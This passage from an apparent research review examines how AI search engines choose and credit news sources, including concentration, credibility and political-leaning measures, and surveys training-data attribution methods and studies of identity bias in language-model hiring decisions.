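The index is 0 when every outlet gets the same number of citations and approaches 1 when a single outlet gets almost all of them. It was 0.83 for OpenAI, 0.77 for Perplexity and 0.69 for Google. Perplexity's index is higher than Google's, even though Perplexity's top 20 outlets have a smaller share of citations, because it cited many more outlets only once or twice. The share of the top outlets is easier to interpret, since the index can rise even when readers see a wider range of outlets. For example, a system that cites two outlets 50 times each has an index of 0. If it also cites eight other outlets once each, the index rises to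 0.73.

These figures should be judged against ordinary search, which people would otherwise have used. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares six AI search engines with Google and Bing, using 55,936 queries sent in July and August 2025. Every AI engine's sources were less concentrated than those of Google and Bing, as measured by the Gini index, though not all the differences were statistically significant. Xu and colleagues likewise found that the five most-cited sites received 20 percent of citations in AI Overviews, while the five most frequent sites on Google's first page had 47 percent of its links. Both comparisons cover all websites, so AI search could still be more concentrated than ordinary search when only news sites are counted.

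AI engines also cited fewer sources, averaging 4.3 pages per response compared with 10.3 results from ordinary search. Grok cited none in 82 percent of its responses.

### How far AI search departs from ordinary search

On average, 29.8 percent of the domains cited in a Google AI Overview did not appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same query. Google describes the Overviews as backed by "top web results", but Xu and colleagues conclude that it uses a separate mechanism to select their sources.

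That is likely, but a missing page did not necessarily rank badly. The researchers collected only the first page of results, so some missing pages may have been on the second. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that AI engines split a question into several searches. A page could rank first for one of those searches without appearing in the results for the user's own words.

The Overviews' sources were on average more credible than the ordinary results, but only when the comparison included results far enough down the page. Credibility scores run from 0 to 1, with Reuters at 1.00, *The New York Times* at 0.86 and Facebook at 0.41.

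| Ordinary results included | Average score, Overview sources | Average score, ordinary results |
|---|---|---|
| First link | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First three links | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| First ten links | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| Whole first page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

About half of all first-page links led to platforms such as YouTube and Facebook, compared with 14 percent of Overview citations. Xu and colleagues think this difference partly explains the Overviews' higher average credibility. However, someone who would have clicked on the first ordinary result gets slightly less credible sources from the Overview.

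An earlier study by Aral, Li and Zuo concluded the opposite, that Overviews cite less credible sources than traditional search. Xu and colleagues point out that it used Media Bias/Fact Check ratings, which sort outlets into broad classes. But when they repeated their own whole-page comparison with that organisation's factuality ratings, the Overviews still scored higher, so the choice of ratings probably doesn't explain the disagreement. The two studies also used different queries and dates.

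### How researchers rate outlets

The credibility score in the table combines several sets of ratings by experts and members of the public, using principal component analysis to find the weighted sum that best captures what the ratings have in common. This reduces the influence of any one rater, but not of assumptions that most raters share. When Xu and colleagues switched to a measure calculated from the links between news sites, the Overviews no longer had a significant advantage.

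Many sites have no score, and the ratings covered 60 percent of Overview citations and 49 percent of first-page links. A score usually applies to a whole domain, which may contain several publications. In Yang's data, Google's models cited indiatimes.com more than any other news domain. It hosts *The Times of India* and other titles, and its score was below 0.5, so every citation to those titles counted as low-quality.

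A domain's score also can't show whether a person or an AI wrote a particular article. Suzgun and colleagues cite an audit of 1,500 American newspapers that classified about 9 percent of new articles as partly or wholly AI-generated. The newspapers rarely disclosed the use of AI, which was most common at small local outlets. An AI search engine that cites one of these articles may be citing the output of another language model. Researchers would have to check individual articles to measure how often this happens.

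Ratings of political leaning are even more open to dispute. Yang used scores based on the outlets shared on Twitter by registered Democrats and Republicans. The scores run from −1 to +1, and Yang counted outlets below −0.33 as left-leaning and those above 0.33 as right-leaning. Left-leaning outlets received 14.5 percent of OpenAI's news citations, 23.6 percent of Perplexity's and 26.3 percent of Google's. Right-leaning outlets received at most 1.2 percent from each.

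Yang calls this a "pronounced liberal bias". The gap between left and right is large, but roughly three quarters or more of each company's news citations went to outlets in the centre category. That category includes *The New York Times* and CNN, so a different cut-off could change the totals considerably. The scores are also based on an outlet's American audience, not its content, and they put the Chinese portal Sina, the Russian business site RBC and Spain's *El País* on the left.

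An equal split between left and right is one possible standard for judging a system's citations. Others are the articles available on a topic, the habits of readers, and the outlets with the best record for accuracy. Using a different standard could change the conclusion about bias. Previous audits of ordinary Google searches also found a tilt to the left, so some of the tilt in AI search may come from ordinary search.

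### Questions, users and the supply of pages

An audit's results depend on which questions it uses. Google showed an Overview for 64.7 percent of trending searches phrased as questions and for only 9.5 percent of the others. Just over half of all the searches were about sport, so the overall 11 percent failure rate may not apply to questions about tax or medicine. In the small number of Overviews on health, about 5 percent of claims lacked support.

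In the BBC-based test, chatbots answered 79 percent of Hindi questions correctly, compared with 89 to 91 percent in the other languages. For the Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and the English pages often gave different details from the Hindi story. When the researchers altered a fact in the question, models that had answered 88 to 96 percent correctly got only 19 to 70 percent right.

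Most audits use new accounts or browsers with no history, which hides the effect of stored information about the user. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) tested this effect in six models with questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. Hagar kept the search results the same across 3,000 runs and changed only a stored note about the user. A note that the user preferred a certain publisher raised that publisher's chance of being among the first three cited sources by 33 to 39 percentage points. A note that the user distrusted mainstream media shifted citations politically to the right. It also increased citations of sources containing misinformation or conspiracy theories by 6.3 points, with large differences between models.

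A system can cite only pages it can reach. BuzzStream, a public relations firm, found that 71 percent of major news sites block AI systems from retrieving their content, according to the American think tank FDD (2026). If outlets of one political leaning block more often than others, citations will tilt the other way regardless of any bias in the model itself. Agreements between publishers and AI companies can also affect which sources are cited. Suzgun and colleagues warn that a chatbot with better access to the BBC had an advantage in their test.

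Counting citations can't separate these causes. To find out whether the model itself favours an outlet, researchers have to control which pages it receives.

### The same text under a different name

Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, gave five models 1,340 questions, each with one article from a left-leaning outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet about the same event. They measured the balance of citations as

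$$\text{CPI} = \frac{L - R}{L + R} \times 100\%$$

where *L* and *R* are the numbers of citations to each side. GPT-4o scored 9.2 percent and Qwen2.5-14B scored 10.6 percent, the highest of the five. The paper describes the latter as being 10.6 percent more likely to cite the left-leaning article. In fact, a score of 10.6 means about 55 citations to the left for every 45 to the right, or 24 percent more.

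Dai and colleagues removed and swapped the outlet names and found that the preference came from the names, not the articles' content. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with 12 models and 3,855 news events. The models had to choose one of three articles, and swapping the outlet labels clearly changed their choices. Most of the larger models favoured whichever articles carried the labels of left-leaning or centrist outlets. Telling the models not to favour any source did little to reduce the preference and sometimes strengthened it.

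Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether a statement's stated author affects how much models agree with it. They had four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) each write 50 short statements on each of 24 disputed topics, including lockdowns, healthcare and Taiwan's sovereignty, for a total of 4,800. Every model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions. One condition gave no author, and the others attributed the statement to a person, to a person from China, France or the United States, to an unnamed language model, or to one of the four models by name. The text stayed the same, so any consistent difference between conditions across the 192,000 ratings must come from the stated author.

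When no author was named, average agreement was above 90 percent for every combination of writer and rater. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. The drop was largest, at 6.2 points, in DeepSeek, a Chinese model. The effect was much larger for statements about international politics.

| Model | Change in agreement on international politics, "a person from China" compared with no author |
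|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | −24.4 points |
| Grok 2 | −14.2 points |
| Mistral | −4.5 points (not significant) |
| o3-mini | −2.6 points |

DeepSeek's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85 percent when the author was "a person" and 0 percent when the author was "a person from China". It explained that a Chinese person should be expected to follow the One-China principle. Its agreement with a similar statement fell from 50 percent to 0 when the label named DeepSeek itself as the author. The model may therefore have been applying the Chinese government's position whenever the label suggested a link to China, rather than showing hostility towards Chinese people. That explanation fits DeepSeek better than Grok 2, an American model. The effect also depended on the topic, as DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements about the war in Gaza when they were attributed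 to a Chinese person.

The changes in the table include the effect of naming any author, and most of the models also agreed less with statements when the prompt named the model itself as the author. Comparing "a person from China" with "a person from France" would isolate nationality better. The models rated statements and didn't choose sources, so the experiment doesn't show that AI search avoids Chinese authors.

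*Brand-as-Memory* (2026) measured how much different labels affect a news page's credibility to models that read the page as an image. Its index exceeds 1 when a label affects credibility more than the evidence in the article does. The index was 1.79 for the outlet's name and 1.45 for its web address, but only 0.07 for the name of the article's author.

Newer models still respond to source labels. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on searches for products, hotels and research papers. A result's position can affect whether a model picks it. In one example from *CITECHOICE* (2026), a government page was cited when it was listed first but not when it was listed fifth. Song and colleagues therefore repeated each search with the results rotated, so that every item appeared once in every position. Every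 model chose the same items more often when they were relabelled with the name of a site it preferred.

A preference for certain sources can be fair. Khan and colleagues found that models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96 percent of the time for medical papers and 19 percent of the time for computer vision papers, which is sensible if the journal's name indicates relevant expertise. A source's name is useful evidence when the model has no other way to check the content.

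A model's preference for certain website names is harder to defend when it outweighs the evidence the model can see, because the user would then get a worse hotel or product. Song and colleagues compared pairs in which one item met one more of the user's requirements than the other. When the worse item came from a site the model preferred and the better one from a site it tended to avoid, and the model chose only one of them, it typically chose the worse item 68 percent of the time. With the sites reversed, it did so only 2 percent of the time.

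## Tracing an output to training data and training stages

If Claire's name lowers her chance of a yes, the link between the name and the decision must come from the model's training. An investigator can ask whether the words of an output appear in the training data, or whether particular training examples changed the output. The answers can differ, since a rejection note might repeat a sentence from a recruiter's blog even if the model would have written the same sentence without training on that blog. Thousands of other texts that share no sentence with the note may have made a "no" more likely for women.

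### Searching the training data for matching text

OLMoTrace searches for matching words. The Allen Institute for AI built it for its OLMo models, whose training data is public. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe five steps:

1. Find every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data and can't be made longer without losing the match.
2. Keep the stretches that are least likely to occur by chance, which are usually long or contain rare words.
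3. Fetch up to ten training passages for each stretch.
4. Merge stretches that overlap and passages that come from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how many words they share with the prompt and answer, using BM25.

For the largest OLMo 2 model, the training data consists of 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens. The search is fast because the software sorts every position in this text in advance, alphabetically by the words that follow it. Finding the matches and fetching the passages takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer. For example, when OLMo wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", the tool found those words in a training document and let the user open the original web page.

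Liu and colleagues warn users not to interpret a matching document as a cause of the output. A common phrase may occur in so many texts that no single one affected the output. Exact matching can also miss a real source. According to *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), renaming the variables in a piece of code breaks the match into short, common fragments, and the true source no longer ranks first.

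The method is especially uninformative about short decisions. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied it to moral judgements by OLMo 2 32B and found that 86 percent of the copied tokens were in the model's reasoning and only about 1 percent were in its decisions. This is partly because a decision contains few words to match. The "no" in Claire's case appears in a vast number of training documents, so finding them would not explain the answer.

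### Estimating what would change without an example

Influence functions estimate how a trained model would differ if it had been trained without a particular example. Retraining the model once for each example would take too much compute. Koh and Liang adapted influence functions from statistics to neural networks in 2017.

The simplest case is a model that consists of one number, θ, trained to minimize its average squared distance from ten values. Nine of the values are 10 and one is 20, so the best θ is their mean, 11. Removing the 20 lowers the best θ by 1, to 10.

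An influence function doesn't remove the 20. It calculates how fast the estimate changes when the 20 starts to count slightly less, and assumes that this rate stays the same all the way to zero. If *w* is the weight of the 20, the estimate is

$$\theta(w) = \frac{90 + 20w}{9 + w}$$

At *w* = 1, the slope of this curve is 0.9, so the predicted drop is 0.9. The prediction is too small because the curve gets steeper as *w* falls, reaching a slope of 1.11 at zero. With 1,000 values instead of ten, the error would be 0.1 percent of the true change.

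The gradient and curvature of the loss give the same prediction, and researchers can calculate both for a neural network. Let the loss, which training reduces, be ½(θ − *z*)² for each value *z*. At θ = 11, the gradient of the loss for the 20 is 11 − 20 = −9. The curvature (the second derivative of the loss) is 1. Dividing the gradient by the curvature and by the number of examples gives −9 / (1 × 10) = −0.9.

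For a model with many weights, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, write the influence of a training example *z* on an output *z′* as

$$\mathcal{I}(z, z') = \nabla_\theta L(z')^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

Here *L* is the loss, which is high when the model gives a text a low probability, and each gradient lists how the loss changes with every weight. The Hessian *H* contains the second derivative of the loss for every pair of weights, and multiplying by its inverse replaces dividing by the curvature. The product $H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z)$ gives the direction the weights would move without *z*, and the gradient for *z′* converts that movement into a change in the output's loss. A positive score means that removing *z* would make the output less probable. Dividing the score by the number of training examples gives the predicted size of the change in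 loss.

### Approximations for large models

The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, but developers of language models usually stop training before that point. The Hessian is also far too large to compute. For a model with 8 billion weights, it would have 64 billion billion entries.

Sindlinger and colleagues compare three approximations. GradSim ignores the Hessian and scores a training example by how similar its gradient is to the output's. TrackStar estimates the Hessian from how gradients vary together across many texts. K-FAC estimates the Hessian separately for each layer, using smaller matrices that are easier to invert.

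*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) applies TrackStar to a model with 8 billion weights and all 365 million passages of its pretraining data, about 160 billion tokens. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict ordinary text. The researchers compressed the gradient for each passage to 65,536 numbers so that they could store and reuse it for every later question.

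To test influence, researchers trained the finished model for one more step on a passage and measured how much more probable a factual answer became. TrackStar was best at finding passages that had this effect, while BM25 was better at finding passages that stated the fact. Many influential passages only reinforced something general, such as which names or countries are common. The passages that influenced an answer (contributive sources) often weren't the ones that stated the fact (corroborative sources), though the two overlapped more in larger models.

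Small tests can overstate how well a tracing method works. In the same study, an older method, TRAK, scored 0.401 for ranking the right sentences near the top when each question had 300 distractors, but 0.001 when it had to search all 19.6 million sentences.

### Checking the estimates by retraining

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) avoid approximating the Hessian by calculating the derivative of an output through every step of the training run. They fix all the randomness in training, such as the order of the examples, so that the data alone determines the final model. To test how well their method predicts the losses of models trained on less data, they retrained the model without a random 1 percent of the examples, then repeated this with other random subsets. For Gemma 2B, fine-tuned on examples of instructions and answers, the correlation between predicted and actual losses was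 0.97. Predictions from TRAK and a version of K-FAC were no better than guessing.

Each output needs three to five training runs, which is feasible for a short fine-tuning run but not for pretraining a large model. Accuracy also falls when the test removes 20 percent of the data, because the method extends a straight line further from the point where it measured the slope, as in the example of the ten values.

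*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that reduces the computation needed to explain many outputs. One pass back through training can measure the training data's influence on a weighted combination of outputs as easily as on a single output. The method measures the influence on a few informative combinations, then uses these measurements to estimate the influence on each output. On a language model with 92 million weights, it was more accurate than other methods given the same number of passes.

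Influence scores that predict the effect of removing random training examples may still be highest for examples that are irrelevant to an output. Sindlinger and colleagues tested relevance by removing every training sentence they could find with a certain property, such as a reflexive pronoun, and training a second model on the rest. For outputs that only the original model got right, they checked whether the removed sentences had high influence scores. Their models were the size of GPT-2 and were trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens.

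For the largest model trained on general text, up to 86 percent of the ten highest-scoring sentences had the target property when the property was a phrase such as "there are few". The figure was at most 30 percent for reflexive pronouns, compared with 100 percent for BM25, and at most 35 percent for facts. K-FAC was the most consistent of the three methods. Some of the sentences without the target property were still plausibly relevant, since "the boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "the boy hurt himself".

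Each score in this test was a sentence's influence on the right answer minus its influence on a wrong one. An investigator could similarly look for texts that made "no" more probable for Claire without also making "yes" more probable.

Many facts had no identifiable source. Removing every sentence that mentioned both parts of a fact (such as Paris and France), and many that mentioned only one, lowered accuracy on the facts the data covered from 18.8 to 15.1 percent in one model and from 20.5 to 17.3 percent in another. The models must have got most of their remaining correct answers from other text or by guessing likely answers.

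Such checks take a lot of computation even for small models. Sindlinger and colleagues' experiments took 1,730 hours on graphics processors, and *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) reports about 5,700 hours to check its attributions by retraining. Without a check, the choice of method can determine the answer. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that no method was best across their tasks, which included filtering toxic and biased training examples. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick the method that supports the claim they want to make.

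### Connecting social bias to the data

A social bias is unlikely to come from one document, so research has mostly studied broad patterns in the data. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) counted gendered words in sentences about 220 occupations in Dolma, the pretraining data of OLMo 7B. Only 28 of the occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. In more than 3 million generated texts, the pretrained model followed these proportions closely and slightly exaggerated the shortage of women. Further training on instructions made the proportions more equal, but stereotypes persisted.

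*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines when such associations appear. The tests compare a model's probabilities for pairs of sentences, such as one that calls Italians lazy and one that calls them diligent. In OLMo 2 1B, the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply in the first 7 percent of pretraining. This preference was stronger for pairs of words that occur together in the training data more often than chance would predict.

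Both results are correlational, since the same social patterns could influence both what people write about Italians and everything else a model learns about them. Yahia and colleagues also compared 25 models whose developers had varied the pretraining data. Leaving out Reddit text brought gender scores closer to neutral on both tests, but moved race scores in opposite directions. Some of these differences may be due to chance. In another set of models that differed only in their random starting points, scores for bias about physical appearance varied by 19 percentage points.

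Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, provide causal evidence that pronouns in pretraining data contribute to gender bias. They chose professions for which OLMo 2 showed a bias, such as interpreting a sentence about a developer more accurately when the pronoun was "he". In the documents that mentioned these professions within a short segment of the pretraining data, they replaced stereotypical pronouns with the opposite ones. They then repeated that segment of training from a saved copy of the model. The bias decreased in models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, for both male-dominated and female-dominated professions.

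Since only the pronouns had changed, the original pronouns must have contributed to the bias. But the experiment covered only a few hundred early training steps, so it doesn't show how much of the effect would remain in a finished model. It also measures the effect of a whole class of documents and can't trace a particular output to a particular text.

### Hiring decisions before and after alignment

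Gao and colleagues suspected that newer models favour Black names because of alignment, or post-training, which follows the first stage of training and teaches a model to follow instructions and match people's preferences. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested the effect of this later training in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*.

The study covered 177 American occupations. For each one, the researchers drew 100 candidate profiles from public data on the skills, education and experience it requires. Every qualification, including grades and years of experience, had a numerical value. GPT-4o helped turn the profiles into realistic résumés. Each résumé had eight versions, one for every combination of male or female, White or Black, and disabled or not, with these details stated near the top. A model then made 400 choices per occupation, 70,800 in all, each between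 two candidates with different profiles.

Because the candidates differed in both qualifications and identity, the researchers could estimate how much weight each had in the choice between candidates *i* and *j*:

$$\ell_{ij} = \sum_g \beta_g\,(a_{gi} - a_{gj}) + \sum_k \delta_k\,(x_{ki} - x_{kj}) + \lambda\,(r_i - r_j)$$

$\ell_{ij}$ is the log-odds of choosing candidate *i* over candidate *j*. For each identity attribute *g*, $a_{gi}$ is 1 if candidate *i* has it and 0 otherwise, so an attribute that both candidates share has no effect. The other terms account for differences in qualifications and the order of the résumés. The weight $\beta_g$ is therefore the effect of attribute *g* on the log-odds when everything else is equal.

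Across 20 aligned models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weight was 0.119 for women, 0.079 for Black candidates and −0.066 for disabled candidates. A weight of 0.119, about the same as for one more year of education, means choosing a woman over an equally qualified man about 53 percent of the time. Every aligned model favoured women and all but two favoured Black candidates, while disability helped candidates with some models and hurt them with others. In past experiments on human employers, Black applicants received 32 percent fewer positive responses than White ones, disabled applicants received 41 percent fewer than others, and women received 4 percent more than men. Those employers weren't choosing between two résumés, so the effect sizes are only roughly comparable.

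Wang and colleagues then compared ten aligned models with their pretrained versions. They report that alignment increased the advantage for women by 396 percent and for Black candidates by 413 percent, and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152 percent. But alignment also increased the weight of every qualification, by 235 to 352 percent. The pretrained models had chosen almost at random, so all their weights were small. Dividing each weight by the weight of a year of education changes the comparison.

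| Attribute | Weight before alignment | Weight after | Equivalent in years of education, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | +0.026 | +0.126 | +1.2 | +1.3 |
| Black | +0.019 | +0.096 | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| Disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 | −1.6 | −0.9 |

Relative to education, the advantages for women and Black candidates grew only slightly. The disability penalty shrank relative to all five qualifications. The larger absolute weights still matter to applicants because, with them, identity changes more decisions. But much of the reported amplification seems to come from the models responding more consistently to everything in a résumé.

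Alignment also made the models reward members of all three groups more for general skills and penalise them more for listing no work experience. For a disabled candidate with average qualifications, these two changes add up to a slight gain, so they can't explain why the absolute penalty grew.

These results are compatible with Yahia and colleagues' finding that post-training left stereotypes largely unchanged, because the two studies measured different things. A model can keep its preference for stereotyped sentences and still learn to favour women when it chooses between job applicants.

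### Whether the alignment data explains the pattern

Comparing matched models provides good causal evidence that alignment as a whole changed the decisions. It can't show which part of alignment did so, because developers train models on many kinds of examples during alignment.

Wang and colleagues examined the training data of Olmo 3, the only model family in their study whose training data is fully open. They used language models to classify the safety-related examples in one of its alignment datasets. These 110,295 examples made up about 5 percent of the dataset. Disability appeared in 4.6 percent of them, race in 5.1 percent and gender in 5.8 percent. The gap was wider among examples that argued for a group's equality, which were 34 percent less common for disability than for gender and 40 percent less common than for race.

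The study attributes the unequal effects of alignment to this imbalance, but the evidence is only correlational. It didn't retrain a model on changed data, and three groups are too few to establish a pattern. The explanation also doesn't fully fit the results, since examples arguing for equality were more common for race than for gender, yet alignment increased the advantage for women more.

They also measured how stating a candidate's identity shifted the model's activations towards choosing that candidate. At the last layer of Olmo 3 32B, alignment made this shift more favourable to women and Black candidates and less favourable to disabled candidates. Activations at the last layer almost directly determine the answer, so this finding mostly repeats the hiring result and doesn't show which training examples caused it. A stronger test would add examples about disability to the alignment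 data, repeat the training, and check whether the penalty for disabled candidates shrinks.

### Why outsiders can rarely use these methods

Outsiders can't use text matching or influence functions without the training data. To repeat part of the training, as Nadkarni and colleagues did, researchers need copies of the model saved during that part, the internal state of the training program, and the data in its original order. Companies that sell access to their models usually keep all of this secret. Liu and colleagues point out that any developer with access to its own training data could offer a tool like OLMoTrace.

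Outsiders can search public collections of web pages instead, but a match would show only that the text was online, not that the developer trained on it. Comparing a model before and after alignment requires less access, but the developer still has to release the pretrained version. Wang and colleagues could test GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 only after alignment, so neither model is in the ten matched comparisons. If the employer uses a model like these, only the model's developer can investigate which training texts made Claire's name count against her.
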